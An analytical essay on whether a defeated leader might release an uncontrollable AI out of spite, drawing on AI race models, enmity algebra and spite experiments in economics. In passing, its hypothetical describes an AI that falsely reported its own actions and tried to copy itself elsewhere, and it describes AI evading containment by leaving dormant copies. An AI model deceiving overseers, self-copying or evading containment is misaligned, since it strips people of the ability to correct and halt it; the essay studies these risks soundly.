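# Would a Defeated Leader Release an Uncontrollable AI out of Spite?

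## What would it mean to release an uncontrollable AI out of spite?

A leader who is losing a war or a struggle for power may still command an artificial intelligence (AI) system. If nobody can reliably direct that system or shut it down, releasing it could ruin the victors, the leader's own country and everyone else. Releasing it out of spite would mean doing so solely to make the victors suffer. The scenario is hypothetical. There is no known case of a leader planning or carrying out such an act, and writers on AI risk mostly address it indirectly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several kinds of people who might release a dangerous AI on purpose, including people who believe machines are humanity's rightful heirs and people who want to retaliate after automation has destroyed their livelihoods. The paper does not include defeated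 rulers in its list.

In a hypothetical case, an invading army is two days from the capital of a mid-sized country. The government has an AI system, built for cyber operations, that runs in a data centre outside the city with no link to public networks. Its engineers do not trust it because, in tests, it gave false accounts of its own actions and twice tried to copy itself onto another machine. The president orders them to connect it to the internet, give it the passwords to the treasury's foreign accounts, disable the shutdown controls and send copies to servers in six countries. When the chief engineer warns that nobody will be able to regain control of the system, the president repeats the order.

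### What the order would set loose

The copies are files of weights, the numbers a trained AI model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs next to nothing, and once it is public nobody can recall it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take it down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy can upload it again. The developer also cannot force a fix onto copies that others hold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are out, and that users can remove a model's safeguards fairly easily.

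Publishing an AI's weights does not by itself mean losing control of it, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them. The president's order both distributes copies and sets the system running with money, network access and no one overseeing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. An AI is uncontrollable if its owner lacks that ability once it is running freely.

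Much of the engineers' distrust concerns misalignment. An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend, and this can happen without any malice or error that a tester would notice. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted the training perfectly but was not the one the researchers intended. The president's engineers face the same problem with a far more capable system, because its good behaviour in the data centre is weak evidence of how it will behave outside.

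According to the report, an AI needs three things to escape control altogether: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and surroundings that give it the opportunity. An order like the president's supplies the opportunity, while the capabilities and the tendency depend on the system. The report's assessment in February 2026 was that existing models fell short, but that was before AI agents broke into real companies' computers that summer.

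The report defines loss of control as any situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme of emergency response on the difference between those two cases. Where recovery is possible, governments would first have to contain the AI by cutting it off from data centres, networks and, in the worst case, electric power. They would then have to eliminate it before turning anything back on, because an AI that works against its pursuers may have left dormant copies on scattered devices. A long loss of power could itself be a disaster, as it would threaten the systems that keep billions of people alive. Because there are copies in six countries, six governments would have to act together, or somebody would have to act on their territory without permission.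 Even a reversible release would therefore mostly harm people who had no part in the war.

### Rescue, denial and threat

Nothing in the order reveals the reason for it, and spite is only one of the candidates.

The president may be hoping for rescue. Political scientists say a losing leader is gambling for resurrection when they take a very risky step because only a lucky result can still save them. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader need not like risk to do this. The leader in their model cares only about staying in office, which requires the backing of more than half of *n* supporters. Whether supporters give it depends on how the war ends, which the model scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If each supporter backs the leader with probability *s*, the leader's chance of survival is roughly Φ(√*n* × (*s* − ½)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.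 Plotted against the war's outcome, this chance forms an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat when the war is going very badly and steep around the point where *s* reaches ½.

To see the effect of this shape, suppose there are 200 supporters and *s* equals the score of the war. A leader who can expect a score of 0.4 has about an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. Now suppose the leader can take a gamble that ends at 0.2 or 0.6 with equal odds. The average is still 0.4, so the country is no better off, but the leader's chance of staying in office rises to about 46 per cent. The bad outcome does the leader little harm, because the chance of staying in office was only about 8 per cent without the gamble.

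Goemans and Fey find this reasoning in Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. Its leaders had concluded that they could not win by the means they were using. They feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy, and they were unwilling to placate the working classes with political reform. They chose submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. Prorok (2013) argues that similar reasoning prolongs civil wars, because leaders whom their own side and their opponents hold responsible for the fighting expect punishment if they lose, and so have reason to extend a losing war.

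Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction because the alternative is a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. The leaders' choice is terrible but not spiteful, because they do not want extinction and would take a safer way to win if they could find one. The president of the invented country might reason the same way, releasing the AI in the hope that it will cripple the invader's supply lines and leave the capital standing.

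The president may also want to keep the system from the enemy, but this motive explains releasing it only if the president fears that the invader already has a copy, or will get one, and would rather the whole world have the system than leave the invader as its only owner. Otherwise it would make more sense to destroy the weights, because publishing them gives the invader a copy along with everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists nation-states among the likely thieves of model weights, and an invading army could also get them by capturing the data centre.

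The president may also have warned the invaders months earlier that the AI would go free if they took the capital. States have built systems to carry out such threats before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching nuclear retaliation even after an attack had killed the leadership, as a precedent for automating launch decisions. It suggests that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. That passage is about nuclear weapons, but an AI could have the same appeal to a state with few other means of retaliation.

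It would be odd for a president to carry out this threat after an invasion, because the threat has already failed and releasing the AI will not make the invaders leave. The president could still do it to make the threats of allies or successors more believable, or could have arranged in advance for a release that nobody could stop. Such an arrangement is a stronger deterrent, but it makes the outcome worse if deterrence fails.

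### Spite and its three kinds

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". The paper is about what AI systems might come to want, but the definition fits a president equally well. Somebody who hurts an opponent to win a war, collect a debt or discourage the next attacker is using the hurt as a means, and would do without it if there were an easier way to get the same result. A spiteful person wants the opponent to be hurt for its own sake. That desire can outweigh the spiteful person's own losses, so a conflict that destroys what both sides own seems less bad to them than it otherwise would.

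A leader can weigh defeat against an AI disaster in the same way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race in which a state considers disempowerment by a rival exactly as bad as a catastrophe such as nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper acknowledges this as a weakness, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines. Spite can reverse that preference, so that a leader considers a rival's victory worse than an AI disaster. In the study of AI races, this would be an enmity above 1. Fear can also reverse it, since a president who expects the invaders to murder the whole population may prefer almost anything to their victory without wishing them harm for its own sake.

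Macé and colleagues distinguish three kinds of spite, and they would lead the president to want different things from the AI.

- **General spite** is a wish to frustrate others whoever they are. A president with this wish would count the ruin of neutral countries as a further gain. The three authors consider a general preference for imposing large costs on other people rare in humans.
- **Vengefulness** is a wish to harm those who have done one wrong or broken some norm. They put retributivism under the same heading, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not their suffering does any good. A preference for punishing at least some perceived wrongs is, in their account, found everywhere among people. The president's targets might include the invaders, but also the generals who changed sides.
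- **Spite towards a group** needs no particular wrong. Belonging to the enemy nation is enough, so the president would want its children to suffer as well as its soldiers. The authors find this more widespread than general spite and think that it played a large part in past genocides and war crimes.

An AI that nobody can control poorly suits the two common kinds of spite. A president who wants revenge, or who hates only the invading nation, has no quarrel with a farmer on another continent. Either would have to overlook, excuse or decide to accept the unwanted damage to the rest of the world. Only a leader with general spite, which is rare, would welcome that damage.

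### Telling the motives apart

The most useful evidence of the president's motive is what they would accept instead of releasing the AI. A president who was gambling for rescue has no more reason to gamble if offered safe passage and a guarantee of remaining in power. One who wanted to deny the invaders the AI no longer needs to release it if shown that every copy of the weights can be wiped before the army arrives. If the release was only a threat, it has succeeded once the invaders turn back. A spiteful president may also accept safe passage and continued power out of self-interest, but will not be satisfied by an offer that leaves the enemy prosperous and asks only for the AI to be destroyed.

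The details of the order also help to show the motive. A president who hoped to win with the AI would give it military targets and keep whatever control the engineers could offer. Disabling the shutdown controls therefore suggests that the president was not trying to win, although it could also be part of a threat, to stop the enemy from cancelling it by seizing the data centre. A threat can deter the enemy only if they know about it, so a secret plan would not serve that purpose.

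A strict test is therefore whether the order still makes sense when there is nobody left to rescue or deter. Suppose the president had secretly arranged for the AI to be released a week after his own death, when the war was over and no successor was still fighting, even though he had the means to delete every copy. Hope of rescue, denial and deterrence cannot explain that order. Spite can, but so can a belief that AIs deserve freedom or ought to replace humanity, so an investigator would have to look at what the president had previously said and done about such ideas.

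The president's statements about the order itself would be weaker evidence. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review of research on revenge by Joshua Jackson and two co-authors. According to the review, people asked to justify their revenge mention deterrence, but often seem to have come up with that reason afterwards. For example, players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. A president could sincerely describe the order as deterrence even if they would have given it without that reason.

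Real motives would also be mixed. A president who already wanted the invaders to suffer might need only a slim hope of rescue to release the AI. Threat and spite are especially hard to separate, because an enemy has more reason to believe a threat from somebody who would enjoy carrying it out. Macé and colleagues suggest that one way spite could arise is as a commitment, since others give way to a party they expect to accept large losses in a fight. If the invaders advance despite the threat, the president still wants to hurt them and has the means to do it.

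## When does hatred of the rival outweigh everything else?

A president who wants the invaders to suffer may still keep the AI locked up, because a disaster would also ruin the president's own people and everyone else. Hatred leads to release only if it outweighs those losses. Researchers who study AI races and economists who study spite have built models that quantify this comparison. The models show how much hatred a leader would need to release the AI and what could substitute for that hatred, though they cannot measure any real leader's hatred.

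### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

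Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reuse the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's win as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

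In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is below *en*, and zero otherwise.

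With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 leads to no disasters, while an enmity of 1 leads to disaster half the time. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 50% |
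| Only its own skill | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous in all three situations. No team wants a disaster, but the teams take risks because they want to win.

Armstrong and colleagues let enmity run only from 0 to 1. They note that it could be higher if teams preferred a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave this case outside the scope of their paper. The same algebra would still work, and it gives a 75 per cent chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 2 and no knowledge of anyone's skill. More importantly, a team that has lost the race hopes that the winner's AI is safe if its enmity is below 1, but hopes that the AI fails if its enmity is above 1. In the second case it would make the AI fail if it could, but the model gives it no way to do so.

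### Later models keep the limit

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the state with the higher score is likely but not certain to win. It also keeps enmity at or below 1. An extension lets governments differ in how much they mind a disaster, because democracies may take more care to avoid one than autocracies. If an autocracy had an enmity of 1 and minded disasters slightly less than the basic model assumes, it would prefer a disaster to a rival's win. The paper does not explore that possibility.

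In some newer models, hatred of the rival is even further from outweighing everything else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the loser of a safe race a payoff between 0 and 1, and gives everyone a loss in a disaster that may exceed the whole value of winning. A disaster can therefore never rank above a rival's safe win. If the winner takes everything and the loss from a disaster is three times the value of winning, the payoffs correspond to an enmity of just 0.25 on the scale of Armstrong and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues chose these payoffs because they think losing control of a superintelligent AI could be far worse than living under a rival's supremacy.

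States can race recklessly even in a model without spite. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two powers that each decide whether to deploy an AI first or wait. If the AI fails, both suffer the same loss, whoever deployed it, so the loss cancels out when a power compares leading with following. Suppose that deploying costs 1, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. Each power then prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than 2, however large the loss from a disaster. If that loss is 10, deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", where both powers race even though they expect to end up worse off.

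This argument does not fit the defeated president. The loss from a disaster cancels out only if the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous AI, and an army two days from the capital can win without one. If the president surrenders, there is no disaster, so the full loss counts against releasing the AI. Tan makes a similar contrast with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting means survival and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

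Some people who have thought hard about losing an AI race put their own enmity well below 1. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Its authors, who live in Britain and the United States and are strongly committed to Western values, had grown more accepting of a Chinese victory. They considered defeat far better than a global catastrophe, provided Western countries kept their autonomy and values. A president facing conquest may have no assurance that the country would keep either.

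Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who take the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to mean that people saw losing to an adversary as worse than *risking* nuclear war. Accepting that risk requires much less enmity than preferring the disaster itself, which the slogan's wording seems to express and which requires an enmity above 1. Suppose a leader faces certain defeat but can take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of victory and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The gamble is worth 0.9 and defeat is worth 1 − *e*, so the leader will prefer the gamble if *e* is above 0.1.

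The first atomic bomb test involved a choice of this kind. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the test. The government had pressed ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Fear of Germany cannot be the whole explanation, because the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

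### The choice of a leader who has already lost

Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation that their race ends when one side wins, whereas a real loser might still build its own AI. The president of the invented country already has an AI. None of these papers analyzes what such a leader would do, but their scale of values can be applied to this case.

Surrender means that the rival wins, which is worth 1 − *e*. Release can end in three ways:

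- With probability *c*, the AI does what the president wants and the regime survives in control of it. This is worth 1.
- With probability *d*, there is a disaster, which is worth 0.
- With the remaining probability, *r* = 1 − *c* − *d*, somebody contains the AI and the rival wins anyway. The president is then worse off by *k* than after surrendering, for example because the victors punish the attempt. This is worth 1 − *e* − *k*.

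The president prefers release when *c* + *r*(1 − *e* − *k*) is greater than 1 − *e*. Collecting the terms in *e* gives the condition:

*e* > (*d* + *r* × *k*) / (*c* + *d*)

The table shows how much enmity the president needs in four cases. In all of them the AI has a 70 per cent chance of being contained.

| Chance of controlled victory | Chance of disaster | Enmity needed if *k* = 0 | Enmity needed if *k* = 0.2 |
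|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.13 |

A president with no hope of victory would release the AI only if they considered the rival's victory worse than a disaster, or a good deal worse if a failed release would bring extra punishment. Without extra punishment, a one-in-ten chance of victory lowers the required enmity from 1, where the two outcomes are equally bad, to 0.67. A president with an enmity of 0.8 would then release the AI for the chance of winning, even though they would rather see the invaders win than cause a disaster.

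More generally, the required enmity falls below 1 whenever *c* is greater than *r* × *k*, that is, whenever the chance of victory exceeds the expected punishment for failure. The relevant chance is the one the president believes in, and losing leaders have reasons to overestimate it. A president with an enmity of 0.8 who wrongly believed in a one-in-ten chance of victory would give the same order as a president who judged the chance correctly but hated the invaders far more.

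Under the same condition, a leader would need intense hatred of the rival to release an AI that is unlikely to cause a disaster. Suppose there is no hope of victory, *k* is 0.2 and the AI has only a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The president would then need an enmity of about 21, because the order would almost certainly bring punishment and achieve nothing. Without extra punishment, the required enmity is 1 however weak the AI is. A president who expects to be hanged even after surrendering faces almost no extra punishment.

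For a spiteful leader, *k* could be negative. Containing the AI might force the invaders to shut down their own networks and power stations, and the president would count their losses as a gain. If that gain exceeded the punishment by 0.1, the enmity needed in the case without hope would fall from 1 to 0.77. A leader could then release the AI for the damage it would do before somebody stopped it, while still preferring defeat to a total disaster.

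### What enmity is made of

A single number for enmity can reflect either hatred or fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that enmity may be high because the states are long-standing rivals or because losing would greatly harm the loser's security. They presume that the United States would not have taken the same risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain.

To separate the two, compare a disaster with a rival's victory and ask how much more each group would lose in the disaster. Let *B* be the extra loss to the rival, *A* the extra loss to the leader's own side and *W* the extra loss to the wider world, meaning everyone who belongs to neither side. The leader gives these losses the weights *b*, *a* and *w*, and counts the rival's loss as a gain. The leader prefers the disaster when:

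*b* × *B* > *a* × *A* + *w* × *W*

Hatred of the rival outweighs everything else exactly when the leader's enmity is above 1. Suppose that in the disaster the rival would lose 10, the wider world 100, and the leader's own side only 2, because defeat would already have taken most of what it had. Let *a*, the weight on the own side's loss, be 1 and *b*, the weight on the rival's loss, be 0.5, so that the leader would sacrifice one unit of their own side's welfare to take more than two from the rival. The rival's loss then counts for 5 in favour of the disaster, and the other losses count for 2 + 100*w* against it, where *w* is the weight on a stranger's loss. The two sides are equal at *w* = 0.03, so the leader prefers to let the rival win if they give a stranger's loss more than 3 per cent of the weight of a compatriot's, and prefers the disaster if they give it less.

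Doubling the hatred from 0.5 to 1 moves this tipping point only from 0.03 to 0.08. The wider world has so much to lose that even slight concern for it can restrain a leader who hates the rival intensely. But a leader may have no such concern, and then only the loss of 2 on their own side restrains them.

Fear affects the tipping point by reducing what the president's own side has left to lose. If the president expects the invaders to murder the population, a disaster would take nothing more from that side, so *A* falls to zero and the tipping point rises from 0.03 to 0.05 with no change in hatred. A generous peace has the opposite effect because it gives the defeated side more to lose.

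Bova and colleagues study a similar arrangement between companies, in which the winner of an AI race promises to donate part of its profits to good causes. In their model, donating half of the prize multiplies every competitor's enmity by 0.625 if competitors regard the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, so an enmity of 0.8 would become 0.5. A victor's promise to share could reassure a frightened leader in the same way, but it does much less to restrain a leader who simply wants the victor to suffer.

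### How economists write down spite and envy

Economists have tested formulas like these with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, such as $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Somebody who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real players often refuse low ones. Similarly, the invaders propose the terms of defeat, and the president can accept them or try to destroy what both sides have.

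Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, explains the refusals by adding the opponent's payoff, multiplied by a weight, to the player's own. The weight is positive for altruism and negative for spite. Each player has a coefficient strictly between −1 and 1, so nobody cares more about an opponent than about themselves. In the example above, this would keep *b* below 1 and the tipping point below 0.08. Under Levine's formula, a leader could prefer disaster only if they gave the wider world almost no weight.

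The weight also depends on what the player believes about the opponent:

weight = (own coefficient + λ × opponent's coefficient) / (1 + λ)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the player's reaction to the opponent's character. If λ is 0.5, a mildly spiteful player with a coefficient of −0.2 gives a weight of zero to a kind opponent with a coefficient of 0.4, and a weight of −0.4 to a very spiteful one with a coefficient of −0.8. Even a mildly altruistic player, with a coefficient of 0.2, gives that spiteful opponent a weight of about −0.13. A leader with no general wish to harm people could therefore come to want an invader's ruin after concluding that the invader was cruel.

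Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, start from a dislike of inequality. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the player's satisfaction is:

*x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

α measures the player's envy, meaning how much the player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Somebody with an α of 4 would pay $1 to take $1.25 from a richer opponent. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α, but however large it is, an envious player never pays $1 to take less than $1 from somebody else, and no longer wants to do harm once the two are equal.

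An AI disaster that leaves everyone with nothing makes everyone equal. Suppose surrender would leave the president's side with 2 and the invaders with 10. Surrender is worth 2 − 8α to the president and total ruin is worth 0, so the president prefers ruin once α exceeds 0.25. This president would be content if both sides had 10, and has no desire to see the invaders suffer for its own sake. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people also enjoy being ahead of others, which would make β negative. They leave these people out because such preferences have almost no effect on the results of the experiments the paper examines.

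These formulas mostly leave out the wider world. In the ultimatum game, the money that players destroy goes back to the experimenter, and Levine assumes that players treat it as thrown away. Fehr and Schmidt treat the question of whom people compare themselves with as an empirical one, and assume that in laboratory games it is the other players. The games can therefore help estimate a person's spite towards an opponent, *b*, but they don't include bystanders whom that spite would harm. For a leader with a dangerous AI, *w* matters at least as much.

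### Why spite can pay

Macé and colleagues point out that spite makes winning a conflict more rewarding, because the opponent ends up with less. It also makes the destruction seem less bad. With a *b* of 0.5, each unit the rival loses feels like a gain of half a unit, so a fight in which the leader's side loses 2 and the rival loses 10 feels like a gain of 3, as long as the leader ignores everyone else.

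Macé and colleagues add that spite does not necessarily raise the expected losses from conflict, because it can also serve as a commitment. In the ultimatum game, a responder with a *b* of 0.5 would refuse any offer below $3.33 out of $10, because the pleasure of taking away the proposer's share would exceed the value of the offer. A proposer who knows this has to offer at least $3.33. A selfish responder might threaten to refuse the same offers, but a proposer who knew the responder was selfish would not believe the threat. The spiteful responder therefore gets a better deal without destroying anything.

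Spite can win concessions only if the other side knows about it and can still change course. Macé and colleagues expect opponents to react too little to spite in an AI system, because they may not know what shaped its preferences or may have committed themselves beforehand. Invaders could fail to react for the same reasons, if they took the president's hatred for a bluff or had promised their own public to accept nothing short of unconditional surrender. The president's spite would then win no concessions, but it would still make releasing the AI more attractive.

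### Whether the weights hold in a collapse

All these calculations treat a leader's weights as fixed, but the experimental evidence is against this. Levine first tried a version in which a player's spite did not depend on the opponent. If players were as spiteful as the refusals in ultimatum games implied, proposers should have demanded much more than they did. Only weights that responded to the opponent fitted the data. *Tractable Model*, an economics paper on reciprocity, ties the weight to an emotional state that changes with how others treat the player. In one game it analyses, two firms choose their output one after the other, and the generosity of the first firm's choice affects both the second firm's emotional state and its output. A president's hatred after the bombing of the capital may therefore have little to do with the president's feelings about the enemy a year earlier.

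Another problem is that Levine's formula is linear in payoffs, which he considers reasonable for small sums of money but obviously unsuitable for large stakes. Someone who gives up $3 to punish a stranger might not give up a proportionate share of their country. But a leader who has already lost almost everything might give up what remains more readily than the formula predicts. The laboratory results do not show which is more likely.

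Unstable weights matter less when predicting choices that people repeat or can reverse, because moods partly average out. But nobody can recall this AI once it is released, so the president's hatred has to exceed the required level only once, for long enough to give the order and have it carried out. If two leaders have lost hope and expect no extra punishment, one whose enmity is usually 0.5 but occasionally reaches 1.5 is more dangerous than one whose enmity is always 0.9.

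A leader in a collapsing capital is also unlikely to compare outcomes this way. Roussel and colleagues concede that they treat nations as rational actors, although real policy comes from many people and groups with their own aims, such as a ruling party that wants to win the next election. One-person rule removes some of this complication, but the ruler may care more about their own fate than the country's, and may act on false reports or in a rage.

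The condition for release is therefore more useful for interpreting a deliberate order than for predicting one. If a leader has weighed the outcomes, sees no chance of victory and expects nothing good from a failed release, an order to release the AI implies an enmity above 1. An order given in a rage implies much less about what the leader wants, though it would release the same AI.

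## How often do people accept a loss in order to hurt someone?

Economists have often measured what ordinary people will give up to hurt someone else, but nobody has measured this in rulers facing defeat. In these experiments, volunteers receive or earn some money and then get a chance to destroy someone else's, with no prospect of profit. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People destroyed money in about 30 per cent of the decisions in which they could, and on average they destroyed a fifth of the amount available to destroy. These averages combine decisions made out of envy, fear, revenge and plain nastiness, and not all of those motives would lead a defeated president to release an AI.

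### Envy and unfairness

In the ultimatum game, a player who refuses an offer of $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8, or 25 cents for every dollar the proposer loses. The refusal does not reveal the motive, because the player may envy the larger share, think the split unfair, want revenge or mildly enjoy harming people. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) cites experiments with higher stakes in which players still regularly refused offers below 30 per cent of the total.

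Their own experiment, the money-burning game, has no offer to refuse. They put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four, and the players first built up money by betting. Two players in each group received a bonus and more money to bet with, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everybody knew this. The favoured players ended up with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Each player could then anonymously destroy the others' money, at a price of between 2p and 25p for each pound destroyed.

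Almost two-thirds of the players paid to burn other players' money, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings. The price did not affect whether people burned money, and only the highest price noticeably reduced how much they burned. At that price, players spent about 15 per cent of their own earnings on burning.

The poorer players targeted money that others had received as gifts more than money that others had won by betting, so they seem to have resented undeserved wealth more than wealth itself. Some favoured players burned money because they expected the others to burn theirs, and retaliated in advance. "So I fried them first," one explained in a questionnaire. In *Fear the evil eye*, the computer carried out only one randomly chosen player's decision, which made retaliating in advance pointless, but almost half the players still burned money.

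### Nastiness and fear

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) invented the joy-of-destruction game to test whether people would destroy someone else's money without envy or a grievance. Forty students at Tilburg University, in anonymous pairs, rated magazine advertisements for pay. Both members of a pair could expect to earn the same. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's pay at no cost to themselves. In the open version, victims knew what their partner had done. In the hidden version, the computer also destroyed a random amount, so victims usually could not tell who was to blame. Students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 per cent in the hidden one.

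Students with low pay did not destroy noticeably more than others, which counts against envy as the motive. Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the destruction to pleasure in being nasty, though they acknowledged that some students might have been retaliating in advance. Destruction was free, so nobody had to accept a loss to hurt someone.

*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews a later, one-round version of the game by Abbink and Herrmann, in which players had to pay a fifth of the value of the damage they did. About 26 per cent of players paid to do damage in the hidden version and 10 per cent in the open one. Most of those who paid expected their partner to do the same to them.

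Another way to remove fear is to let only one of the two players destroy anything. Results from such experiments vary. Abbink and de Haan found no destruction, Simunovic and colleagues found it in 4 per cent of cases, and Kessler and colleagues found it in 15.5 per cent. Chowdhury and colleagues found it in 11 per cent in a version where destruction was free. The first two teams also ran versions in which both players could destroy, and whoever struck first was safe from the other. The rate then rose to 78 per cent for Abbink and de Haan and to about half for Simunovic and colleagues.

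Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) sorted 300 students by their motives for destroying a partner's money in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*. Each student decided several times whether to destroy half of the partner's money, at no cost to themselves. In one part they could base their choice on whether the partner had destroyed theirs, and in another they faced a richer partner who had no choice to make. Five students (1.7 per cent) destroyed the money every time. Another 6 per cent did it to level the payoffs, and 45 per cent did it only in response to a hostile partner. Almost all the rest never did it.

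These students were also no more destructive when the damage could be blamed on chance. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a difference like the one Abbink and Herrmann found.

Unprovoked nastiness therefore seems uncommon, even when it costs nothing. But the president of the invented country has been provoked, so the 45 per cent who retaliated are a better comparison than the 5 per cent who did harm unprovoked. Vendetta games, in which two players take turns stealing from each other at a cost, are an even closer comparison. Karakostas and colleagues found that players did harm in 60 per cent of their decisions in these games, the highest rate of any type of game studied.

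### Revenge with nothing left to deter

These rates may be relevant even to a leader whose war is over, because people don't retaliate only to discourage the next attack. Deterrence is often an afterthought, according to *Revenge* (Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, 2019), the review that Macé and colleagues quote. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested this by letting players punish someone who had broken a social norm without that person ever finding out. Both victims and onlookers often paid to do so, even though a secret punishment cannot teach the offender a lesson.

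There is also evidence that people consider what a punishment will achieve. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* cites earlier experiments, including work by Crockett and colleagues, in which players who met only once adjusted their punishments to the likely consequences. McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, goes further and argues that the goal of revenge is deterrence.

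The two views are compatible if McCullough is explaining why the desire for revenge exists and the experiments show what it feels like. Revenge may have become part of human nature because it deterred attackers, and a president could still feel the desire when there are no more attacks to deter. The president might feel it less strongly, or act on it less readily, than a leader with a future to protect, but the secret punishments suggest that the desire would not disappear.

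### Revenge that spreads to other people

In most of these games the damage falls on one chosen person, whereas an uncontrollable AI would also harm people who had no part in the war. Grosch and Rau ran an experiment, also reviewed by Jeon and Mago, that came somewhat closer. People did a task, but only some were paid, under a discriminatory rule that ignored how well they had worked. The unpaid workers destroyed more of their paid co-workers' money than unpaid workers did under fairer rules, although the co-workers had not made the rule. The co-workers had still benefited from it, though, while a farmer on another continent gains nothing from the president's defeat.

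Müller and colleagues found that destruction fell almost to zero when they presented the choice as paying to reduce a group's common property. Part of the reason may be that each unit spent took only one unit from each of the other members, whereas in most experiments one unit spent destroys several. Even so, this game resembles an AI disaster more than the others do, because the leader would be destroying something shared with everyone else.

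War may weaken such restraint. In Indonesia, Chuah and colleagues found that people who had experienced the civil conflict in Aceh were more likely to destroy another person's money, especially if that person was of another ethnicity. Anger has a less predictable effect. Zeitzoff made people angry in two Israeli cities and found that anger increased destruction in the city less exposed to rocket fire but reduced it in the city more exposed. Across both cities, people who had personally experienced more violence were more destructive.

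Deciding in a group can also make people more destructive. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Bauer and colleagues found that the rate of destructive choices rose from about 4 to 13 per cent when people decided in groups and nobody could trace the choice to one member. It fell again when members had to justify themselves to each other. Members of a war cabinet that votes to release the AI can share the blame, unlike a president who gives the order alone.

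### The wish for eternal punishment

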